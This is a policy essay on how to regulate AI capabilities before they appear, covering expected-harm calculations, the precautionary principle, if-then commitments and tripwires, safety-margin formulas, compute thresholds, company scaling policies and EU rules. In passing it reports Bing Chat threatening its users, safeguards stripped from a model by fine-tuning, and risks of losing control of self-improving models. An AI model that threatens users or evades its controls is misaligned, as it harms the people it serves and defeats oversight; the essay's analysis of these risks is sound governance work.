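A calculation with hypothetical numbers helps show what the parties disagree about. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that releasing a model with that ability without safeguards would cause 10,000 units of harm. Suppose also that safeguards cost 100 units and prevent all of the harm. The expected harm of releasing the model without safeguards is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 units, which is more than the 100 units the safeguards cost, so the developer should add them.

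Now suppose that the developer can test the model first. The test never raises a false alarm, but it sometimes misses an ability that is there. If p is the chance that the ability is present before the test, and s is the share of cases in which the test catches it, then after a clean result the chance is

P(present | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

For a test that catches the ability 80% of the time, this is 0.004/0.984, or about 0.4%. For one that catches it 40% of the time, it is 0.012/0.992, or about 1.2%.

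| Situation | Chance the ability is present | Expected harm if released unguarded | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 2% | 200 | Add safeguards |
| Clean result, test catches 80% | 0.41% | about 41 | Release |
| Clean result, test catches 40% | 1.21% | about 121 | Add safeguards |

The decision changes when the chance falls below 1%, which requires a test that catches the ability slightly more than half the time. The better test is worth paying for. It finds the ability in 1.6% of all cases, where the developer then spends 100 on safeguards, and otherwise leaves an expected harm of 41, so the average cost is about 42 instead of 100. The weaker test is worth nothing for this decision, because the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. A rule that requires testing but ignores how good the tests are could therefore add cost without changing any decision. (How often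 real tests miss an ability is usually uncertain too.)

The answer depends heavily on the 2% chance. If it were 5%, a clean result on the better test would still leave an expected harm of 104, so the developer should still add safeguards. If it were 0.9%, the developer could release the model without any test. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a capability nobody has observed, and few forecasts in this field have a track record that would show who is right.

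The calculation also leaves out the benefits that people lose while they wait. If building the safeguards delays the release, and users lose 150 units of benefit from the delay, the total loss from guarding is 250, which is more than the loss from an untested, unguarded release. These lost benefits can be large. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the argument that overregulation of nuclear power kept it from replacing dirtier energy, and says that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

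The table also omits who bears each loss. The developer pays for safeguards, but strangers may suffer most of the harm. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, its own expected loss from an unguarded release is 20 units, and it would release the model without testing. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure and add that it is unclear whether existing liability law covers such harms well. Regulators may favor caution, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a useful product that arrived late. A developer and a regulator who agree on every number in the table may still want different decisions, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to either of them.

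### The precautionary principle

The example also assumes that the harm has a known limit. Many who want early action doubt this, and some appeal to the *precautionary principle*, the idea of guarding against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Versions of the principle differ greatly. The weak form holds only that uncertainty about a harm is no excuse for postponing measures that are worth their cost. Almost nobody who accepts the calculation above could object to this form. The European Union endorses a version of this kind, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes the principle.

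The strong form of the precautionary principle, as Winter and Bullock describe it, prohibits any action that might endanger public health or safety until its proponent proves it safe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* comes close to this. It proposes that states decide which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before development begins.

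The best argument for acting on a projection is that some mistakes are irreversible. A dangerous model that a company decides not to release still exists, and someone may steal or leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. The Centre for Future Generations also cites research in which people stripped the safeguards from a model for as little as $200. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, whereas a developer can usually remove a safeguard if a better test later shows it is unnecessary. This is a reason to risk adding an unnecessary safeguard rather than omitting a necessary one, even if the expected harm from each mistake is about equal.

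This supports temporary precautions much better than permanent ones. Regulation can also be hard to undo, and Winter and Bullock warn that it tends to be "stickier" than people expect. Delaying AI could also cause permanent harm if people die for lack of a medicine it would have helped to discover. And Winter and Bullock expect research to continue in authoritarian countries if companies in democratic ones stop, so a ban might not reduce the long-run danger.

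Another problem with the strong principle is that its demand for proof of safety amounts to a ban, because tests cannot prove that an ability is absent. Winter and Bullock reject the strong version because it ignores that regulation may do more harm than the risk it addresses. Taken literally, the principle also rules out the ban, since nobody can prove that a ban is harmless.

Some scholars argue that the principle is still justified for truly catastrophic harm. They reason that the extinction of all life would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. If the harm in the worked example is infinite, a clean test result doesn't change the decision unless the test never misses. Winter and Bullock accept this in theory but reply that the potential benefits may also be infinite, because AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both are infinite, the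 expected net benefit is undefined.

A more useful assumption is that the harm is enormous but finite. If it is 1,000,000 units, a clean result from the 80% test still leaves an expected harm of about 4,000, so the developer should add safeguards. A clean result would justify releasing without them only if the test caught the ability about 99.5% of the time. Greater severity therefore requires stronger evidence for release, but evidence can still justify it.

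Winter and Bullock prefer to start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They call this a rough heuristic. It is weakest for the worst risks, because no one could look back on an invention that killed everyone.

### Tying rules to evidence

Past experience often supports those who want rules to follow evidence. Winter and Bullock give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. SB 1047 might have become obsolete as quickly. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. In both cases, legislators knew roughly what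 worried them but based the rule on a feature of the technology that was about to change.

Casper and colleagues quote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen academics, as saying that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. That condition leaves room for cheap or easily reversed measures on weaker evidence. In the worked example, someone who doubts the 2% has good reason to oppose a safeguard that costs 190 units, but much less reason to oppose one that costs 5.

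Others doubt that such probabilities mean anything. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, write in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that it is not meaningful to estimate the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks), because there are no past data with which to calibrate the estimate. This objection is stronger for conjectured capabilities than for forecast ones such as offensive cyber skill, which had a measured trend before OpenAI judged any model High. People who refuse to give a number must still decide what to do. In the worked example, an unguarded release costs less only if the chance is below 1%, so anyone who recommends it on grounds of cost is acting as though the chance were that low.

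A related proposal is to regulate only once researchers understand the *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. This is the right risk to consider, because a model that repeats what is in every library does little extra harm. But nobody can measure the marginal risk of a model that does not exist, and Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of it will be somewhat speculative. Requiring a measurement before acting therefore means waiting for a demonstration.

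### Why evidence may not arrive by itself

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence is likely to come. Casper and colleagues argue that evidence about AI often will not come, or will be biased, because companies control much of it and researchers study what is easy to measure. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the choices that caused it, so outside researchers could not learn from them.

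Companies even have a legal reason not to investigate risks too closely. Casper and colleagues quote advice to US firms warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later help the other side in court. A company that writes down a danger may therefore be worse off than one that never investigated. A law requiring every developer to document its risk assessments would remove that advantage of not investigating.

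A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine safe flights were too few to rule out a serious rate of failure, as a short run of clean test results would be.

Their most pointed comparison is with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. To show how similar the language is, they print three unlabelled quotations: one from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and one from the letter by Lofgren and others. They also object that five of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 article had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

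The comparison has limits, since similar words do not show similar motives, and an author's affiliation does not make an argument wrong. Tobacco is also a poor match for projected capabilities, because smoking was already killing people and the industry was disputing existing evidence. Fossil fuels are a closer match, because oil companies' own research projected serious climate damage and the companies did not share that projection with the public. For AI, the fossil fuel case mainly gives outsiders a reason to want disclosure of companies' internal forecasts and test results, and only indirectly a reason to restrict a model.

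Casper and colleagues make much the same distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, and *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models with the government, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting shutdown procedures. By their count, as of February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted only one of the 15, a government institute for AI.

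Training compute is a weak guide to ability, so a compute threshold is a bad basis for banning models because it will often pick out the wrong ones. If the threshold only determines who must register, a mistake means some company does a little unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that the measures would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. Another objection is that disclosure could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but say this would happen because the information had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

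Those replies are convincing for registration and incident reports, but less so for independent risk assessments, which can be expensive and may expose trade secrets. Most of the measures also produce evidence about existing models. To help with projected capabilities, companies would have to disclose their forecasts, including what they expected of their next model before training it, how they made the forecast, and how the model turned out. Regulators could then build the track record that forecasting lacks.

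### California's broader view of evidence

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise California on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted, rejects the idea that policymakers must wait for observed harm, even though Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of the 2024 article. The report counts historical comparisons, simulations, adversarial testing and theoretical prediction as evidence too. Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

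The nuclear example shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but it also sets a high standard. Physicists could predict the explosion because they had a well-tested theory of how it would happen. No comparable theory connects training compute to a model's ability to plan a cyberattack, and the statistical links between the two are much weaker evidence. A projection may still justify precautions, but its weight should depend on how accurate past projections have been in the same domain.

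Waiting also has a drawback that discussions of catastrophe usually leave out. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show how technical decisions can persist after their risks have become obvious, because so much else depends on them. They conclude that policymakers can build in safety more easily early on. In their tobacco example, the suppression of independent research weakened state efforts to protect consumers and led to expensive litigation that could have been avoided. They do not claim that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives.

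They also found that the evidence changed quickly between their draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. In those months, OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two years after the veto, OpenAI had classed Astra's cyber skills as Critical. This weakens the 2024 argument that such dangers were too hypothetical to plan for, though it does not prove that SB 1047 would have helped.

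Bommasani and colleagues take no position on particular bills, but they recommend greater transparency, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harm after release. Casper and colleagues want many of the same measures. Both groups would use rules to produce evidence now, so they are closer than the argument over "evidence-based policy" suggests. The remaining dispute is whether a state should restrict a model because of a projection alone. If-then commitments are one proposed compromise, because they set the response in advance but impose it only when the evidence arrives.

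### Resilience instead of prevention

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, a society's ability to withstand a harm, recover from it and adapt, over prevention. Bengio and colleagues describe measures that do not involve the AI model, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. Better software security and faster repair of flaws would offer similar protection against cyberattacks.

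Resilience is attractive because it depends less on a correct forecast. Controls on reagents work against attackers who use a foreign model, a stolen model or no AI at all, so they are useful even if the projected capability never appears. Resilience can also change the decision about a model. If stronger defences cut the possible harm in the worked example from 10,000 to 4,000 units, and the chance of the capability stays at 2%, the expected harm falls from 200 to 80. Releasing the model without safeguards then costs less than spending 100 on them.

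But work on resilience also has to begin on the basis of a projection, because hospitals, software companies and water utilities may take years to improve their defences. Many thousands of organisations would have to do this work, whereas only a few developers would have to add safeguards to their models. If the utilities move slowly, only the developers' safeguards protect them in the meantime.

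Layered defences can also be weaker than they look. Suppose that each of three layers stops 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same attacks defeat all three layers, one in ten gets through. Bengio and colleagues warn that the widespread use of a few AI models creates shared vulnerabilities. If many defenders relied on the same model, the same attack could defeat them all. Bengio and colleagues also expect layered defences to help mostly with accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and less with systemic risks such as labour market disruption.

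Resilience is the best of these approaches for limited, recoverable harms, such as most fraud and many cyberattacks. It works poorly against harms from which society could not recover, and the case for preventing access to the capability is much stronger for those. Most plans will need both approaches, and the balance depends on how bad the worst case is and how soon defences could be ready.

### Building the power to act

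Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose *radical optionality*, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later. They propose this because they see a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and because they think it is deeply uncertain what such AI could do. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will require some government oversight, and that building the institutions for it takes years.

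If those assumptions hold, a government gains little by committing to one forecast. It should instead get better information and hire people who understand it, so that it can respond to several possible futures. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, audits, government testing of models, whistleblower protection, better pay for technical staff and stronger standards against the theft of model weights. Preventing theft directly preserves the option of delaying a model's release, which a government loses if a foreign state steals the model first.

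Most of this would cost companies little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock would also let governments spend almost without limit, arguing that a policy with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth the money if it had a 5% chance of helping. This resembles the argument about infinite harm that they distrust, because both let very large stakes outweigh a small probability. The reasoning is safer here because only money would be lost, but public money has other uses, and large stakes don't show that a particular programme will help.

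They answer the objection that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected bodies should supervise the agencies, and that most of the measures they recommend provide information and expertise rather than the authority to impose heavy restrictions. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use such powers against its political enemies, and they point to a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to them to be punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

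That restraint is sensible, but a government could follow nearly all of this advice, learn before anyone outside the company that a new model was dangerous, and still have no legal means of stopping its release. It might then have to ask the legislature for new powers, and Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. The conditional rules that Winter and Bullock support could provide those powers, but only if legislators pass the rules before the government needs them.

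## How can a rule be written to take effect before the capability arrives?

A company or legislature can adopt a rule today that has little effect until a model approaches a particular ability. An if-then commitment is a rule of this kind in which the developer also promises to delay release or further development until the required safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explained the design in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. That December he proposed specific triggers in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*.

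People with very different forecasts can agree to such a rule. Someone who expects a dangerous ability next year will expect the safeguards then too, and someone who thinks the ability will never appear gives up little by agreeing, beyond having to test for it. Such rules can also help safety teams grow. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, reports seeing firms hire more security and safety staff once their leaders realised that unfinished safeguards could hold up the next model.

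### The parts of an if-then commitment

The design starts with a threat. In Karnofsky's main example, a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model with the same expertise would give an adviser to everyone who could use it, including terrorists. (They might still fail for other reasons, such as controls on materials.)

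The *tripwire* is the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious. Karnofsky sets it where a malicious person with the model's advice would have a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. He specifies that this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the field. Without those details, two testers could disagree about whether the same model had reached the tripwire, since a model that greatly helps a trained biologist may be of little use to a novice.

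Karnofsky argues that many harmful abilities do not need a tripwire, because if an easy safeguard would deal with the threat, the developer can add it as soon as the risk seems plausible. He reserves tripwires for abilities that might appear fairly soon, need difficult safeguards and could do enormous damage, meaning a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. Fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents. His six candidates are helping novices with chemical or biological weapons, helping state programmes with such weapons, helping state cyber operations, speeding up the discovery or use of software flaws, making mass persuasion much cheaper, and automating AI research. He calls the list a sketch, and nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of those threats.

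Next, the developer needs a test. The most direct test would be to have novices try to build a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Researchers can instead give people harmless tasks of similar difficulty and compare those who have the model with those who do not, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers have therefore used cheaper tests, such as questions about biology, which are deliberately easier than the tripwire. A model that scores badly on these is unlikely to help a novice much, but a high score leaves the question open.

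Developers need harder tests ready for when that happens. Karnofsky proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes, no practical test remains that could show it lacks the ability, and he suggests the developer act as though the model may have it. Even hard tests do not stay hard for long. METR spent months devising AI research tasks that take an expert eight hours, but Painter reported in February 2025 that models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours.

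In the weapons example, the developer must ensure that a determined user reliably fails to get the advice and that a terrorist group is highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. Both safeguards are needed because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. This is also an argument against publishing the weights of such a model, although Karnofsky leaves that question open because open models have large benefits.

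If the safeguards are late, the developer must not deploy or store the model. Because the ban covers storage, a developer that discovers the ability after training has already broken the rule, so in practice it has to pause training when the warning signs appear. How early they must appear depends on how quickly models improve and how long the safeguards take to build.

### Calculating the safety margin

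Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build safeguards. Its models could pass the warning level the day after a test, and the company would find out three months later. The safeguards would be ready six months after that. The warning level therefore has to be low enough that models reach it nine months before they reach the danger level.

If ability doubles every *d* months, the level nine months earlier is 2^(−9/d) of the danger level. With a testing interval T and a building time S, both in months, the general formula is

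trigger ÷ danger level = 2^(−(T + S)/d) ÷ e

Here *e* allows for weak elicitation. If attackers could get twice as much out of a model as the testers did, *e* is 2 and the trigger has to be half as high. The table uses METR's doubling times since 2024 (89 days) and since 2019 (about seven months), and four months as an intermediate case.

| Doubling time | Trigger with a 9-month lead | The same, if testers elicit half the ability | Trigger with a 12-month lead |
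|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| 4 months | 21% | 11% | 13% |
| 7 months | 41% | 21% | 30% |

If the danger level were a time horizon of 40 hours, a four-month doubling time would put the trigger at about 8 hours, or 4 hours with the allowance for elicitation. An early trigger also has the advantage that the company could measure it. The company could not reliably measure the danger level, because METR considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable.

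A trigger as low as 12% or 21% is less demanding than it sounds, because reaching it only requires the company to start building the safeguards. The company has to stop only if they are not ready in time. A forecast that is too cautious therefore does much less harm than one that is too relaxed. If the company assumes a four-month doubling time and the true figure is seven, its safeguards are ready almost seven months early. If it assumes seven and the true figure is four, they can arrive almost four months late.

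The company can also reduce the margin. With a four-month doubling time, testing monthly instead of quarterly raises the trigger from 21% to 30%. If the company still tests quarterly but prepares enough in advance to finish the safeguards in two months instead of six, the trigger rises from 21% to 42%.

The formula needs a measure that can double, such as the time horizon. It does not work for a score out of 100, or for an ability that appears suddenly, because there is no weaker form of that ability to measure first. For sudden abilities, the developer has to watch a simpler skill that the dangerous one requires, or use a trigger that does not depend on ability.

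The formula also assumes that the pace stays constant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own capability index. That index does not measure time horizons, but as an illustration, if a four-month doubling time shortened by the same factor, the trigger would fall from 21% to 5%. Companies may also be slow to notice faster progress. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic told investors it had not always recognised such progress immediately and might miss it again. Each month of delay adds a month to the lead that the trigger needs.

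### The margins in company policies

Anthropic's early policy required new tests after a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Doubling training efficiency therefore doubles effective compute on the same hardware. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows two- to sixfold, effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, and a fourfold rise takes about five to seven months.

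METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that are not yet at the frontier, requires a full round of tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months. The time limit is meant to catch improvements made after pretraining. Six months is a long time between tests, though. If the safeguards also take six months, the trigger has to come 12 months before the danger level, which on the fastest trend means setting it at 6% of that level.

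The template partly makes up for this by requiring the developer to argue before each increase in scale, using test results and scaling laws, that the next model will not cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party has to approve the argument. The developer also publishes the score below which it is confident that a model lacks the ability and the score it would expect from a model that has it, so outsiders can see the margin between them. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate, it halts frontier development. METR leaves the scores blank, so a developer could follow the whole procedure and still choose a very small margin.

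Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, used early-warning tests for "critical capability levels." If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. More precise tests make sense when the first test was crude, but this option also lets a company continue when its safeguards are behind schedule. The framework also left the choice of safeguards for each level to case-by-case decisions.

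OpenAI's 2023 policy required stronger security once the company reached its High level or forecast that it would. The 2025 version keeps some of this by starting on safeguards early. OpenAI has since added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

Anthropic now has a threshold that a forecast alone can meet. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), it applies when the company observes or anticipates AI doubling the normal pace of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Including forecasts in the threshold has much the same effect as a safety margin, but outsiders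 can't easily check what a company expects.

Even outsiders with good access may disagree with the company. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Measurement may not settle such a question, since METR's estimate that progress was 1.9 times as fast has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a doubling is well within that range.

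Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, six months after the company completely rewrote the policy. Frequent revision is reasonable while the science is young, but a policy doesn't constrain a company very much if the company can move a threshold as its models approach it. METR's template requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks in advance and requires the company to publish a log of changes.

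### Compute thresholds

A rule can use training compute as its trigger without any test of the model's abilities, because a developer can calculate the compute in advance. Training a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP (6 × 1.1×10^11 × 1.5×10^13).

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The US threshold is ten times the EU one, and at recent growth rates the largest training runs grow that much in about 17 months. The US order also covered data centres with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

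*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why regulators found compute thresholds attractive. Scaling laws made the results of a training run roughly predictable, and the chips and energy it needed were scarce enough to track. Only a few wealthy companies could afford the largest runs, so a high threshold spared everyone else. The threshold in the EU AI Act was low enough to include GPT‑4 and similar models. It also helps a regulator with a small staff decide where to look first, while neither of the Act's other routes, an evaluation or a decision by the European Commission, does so by itself. These are good reasons to use a compute threshold, but they do not show that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and lawmakers expected to adjust both numbers.

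A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As companies use more compute, more models cross it, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold each year, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model with a tenth of the compute, well below the threshold, in 15 months to a little over three years.

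Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or spending more compute when it runs. Extra inference compute is the hardest to cover with a training threshold because it adds nothing to the training total. As an illustration, not a measurement, Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. Such a model would fall below the European threshold by a factor of ten. None of the European, US and British schemes that Ansari compares sets obligations based on inference.

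Caputo made a similar argument in January 2025, when companies were starting to rely on reasoning models. The European threshold counts cumulative training compute, and Caputo doubted that it could cover reasoning at the time of use without stretching the wording quite far. Later evidence has supported this concern. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A regulator who watched only training compute would therefore have missed it.

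Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for a first screening, with other rules for what happens after training. That seems right, because a capability test can then correct errors in that screening. Exempting models below the threshold needs more care, because some of them will be as capable as models above it.

Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI use. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but that rating covers only availability, and none of the 20 works adequately against a state that runs a model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model. A cloud company can check its customers and keep records, but not for someone who runs an open model on their own hardware.

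### How the commitments have held up

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023 and committed to pause deployment and development if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Karnofsky, who had joined the company and led the rewrite, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the pledge was never as firm as it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making it seem firmer. METR's original proposal also had an exception for a company that thought its rivals' models were already too dangerous.

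One of Karnofsky's reasons is that the next set of safeguards was not achievable. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights against the most capable states, perhaps within two years. RAND researchers had judged that level of security not yet possible. Anthropic could have met the requirement only by stopping development, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so much that the effect was similar. He thought companies close behind would treat such a pause as an opportunity.

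He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but also cannot show that it is high. His example is the safeguards that Anthropic added for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped development in this position would probably look as if it were crying wolf. This is a serious problem for the whole design, because a good safety margin makes a company act before the danger is clear to anyone else.

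The old policy also put pressure on the people who assessed risk, because a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. The most useful lesson for anyone who writes such a rule may be that a company should have less of a role in interpreting a test the more a positive result would harm it. Removing the penalty reduces the pressure, and so would giving the decision to an outside body, as METR's template does. Anthropic has dropped the penalty and moved towards outside review.

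The record before the change was mixed. Karnofsky believes that the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons, because many teams had to work towards one public goal. But he worries that the focus on protecting the weights took effort away from ordinary security improvements. He concludes that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

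Anthropic now publishes its recommendations for the whole industry separately from its own plans. Its Risk Reports describe the danger from its current models, and its Roadmap sets dated goals. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026. This is some evidence that the goals have an effect without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

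Critics think Anthropic gave up the commitments that mattered, which were to slow down or stop. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists their loss among his complaints about the company, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Karnofsky himself had written in 2024 that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He expected the commitments to serve as a trial for regulation, which he thought could follow in as little as two years or so.

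Little of that regulation had arrived by February 2026. Karnofsky found that the most promising laws and bills often required companies to have a policy of this type, but that none came close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. Some critics conclude that the strategy failed and that it took up much of the AI safety community's money and staff for years, when advocates could have pressed for measures that take effect at once, such as liability for harm or limits on building data centres. Defenders reply that legislators were even less willing to slow AI down directly. The critics are right that the push for conditional rules produced few binding triggers, but it is much less clear that direct rules would have done better, since California's SB 1047 also failed.

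Karnofsky did not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, but TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Unlike a capability test, an incident triggers a pause only after something has gone wrong.

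Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause when it proposed common thresholds on 30 November. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building models beyond each threshold, starting with reliable monitoring of a model's behaviour. OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, although Pachocki acknowledges its limits as a shared measure. InfoCom notes that outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's private code.

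In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, still rejects a pause but proposes legislation to pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. A law that bound every leading developer would answer Karnofsky's objection that a cautious company only falls behind. But it would not make impossible levels of security achievable, and regulators would still have to act in the grey zone, before anyone could show that the risk was high.

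## What do governments require and prepare for in advance?

Some laws now require AI developers to plan for abilities their models do not yet have. The European Union's rules are the most detailed. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements and decisions about individual models. Most of these rules let the developer decide how much ability is too dangerous. Governments also need to make their own preparations, such as deciding which agency would respond if a model escaped its developer's control, and they can start before any model has demonstrated that ability.

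### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the main provision on such models, defines this as a risk that comes specifically from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market. The effect may come from the model's wide reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Harm counts if it is reasonably foreseeable, even if it has not happened.

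Companies must test these models adversarially. *Article 55* (activeMind.legal) also requires them to assess and reduce the risks of developing, selling and using the models. *Recital 114* (European Commission), part of the Act's preamble, particularly emphasizes testing before a model first goes on the market and also calls for continuous assessment.

These duties are broad enough to cover an ability that nobody has observed, but they give companies little guidance on how to handle one. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific. Each company that signs agrees to write a safety framework, several parts of which concern future models.

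For each systemic risk it identifies, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company also describes the safeguards that each tier would require. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use another test of whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not allow this alternative for the four risks it specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

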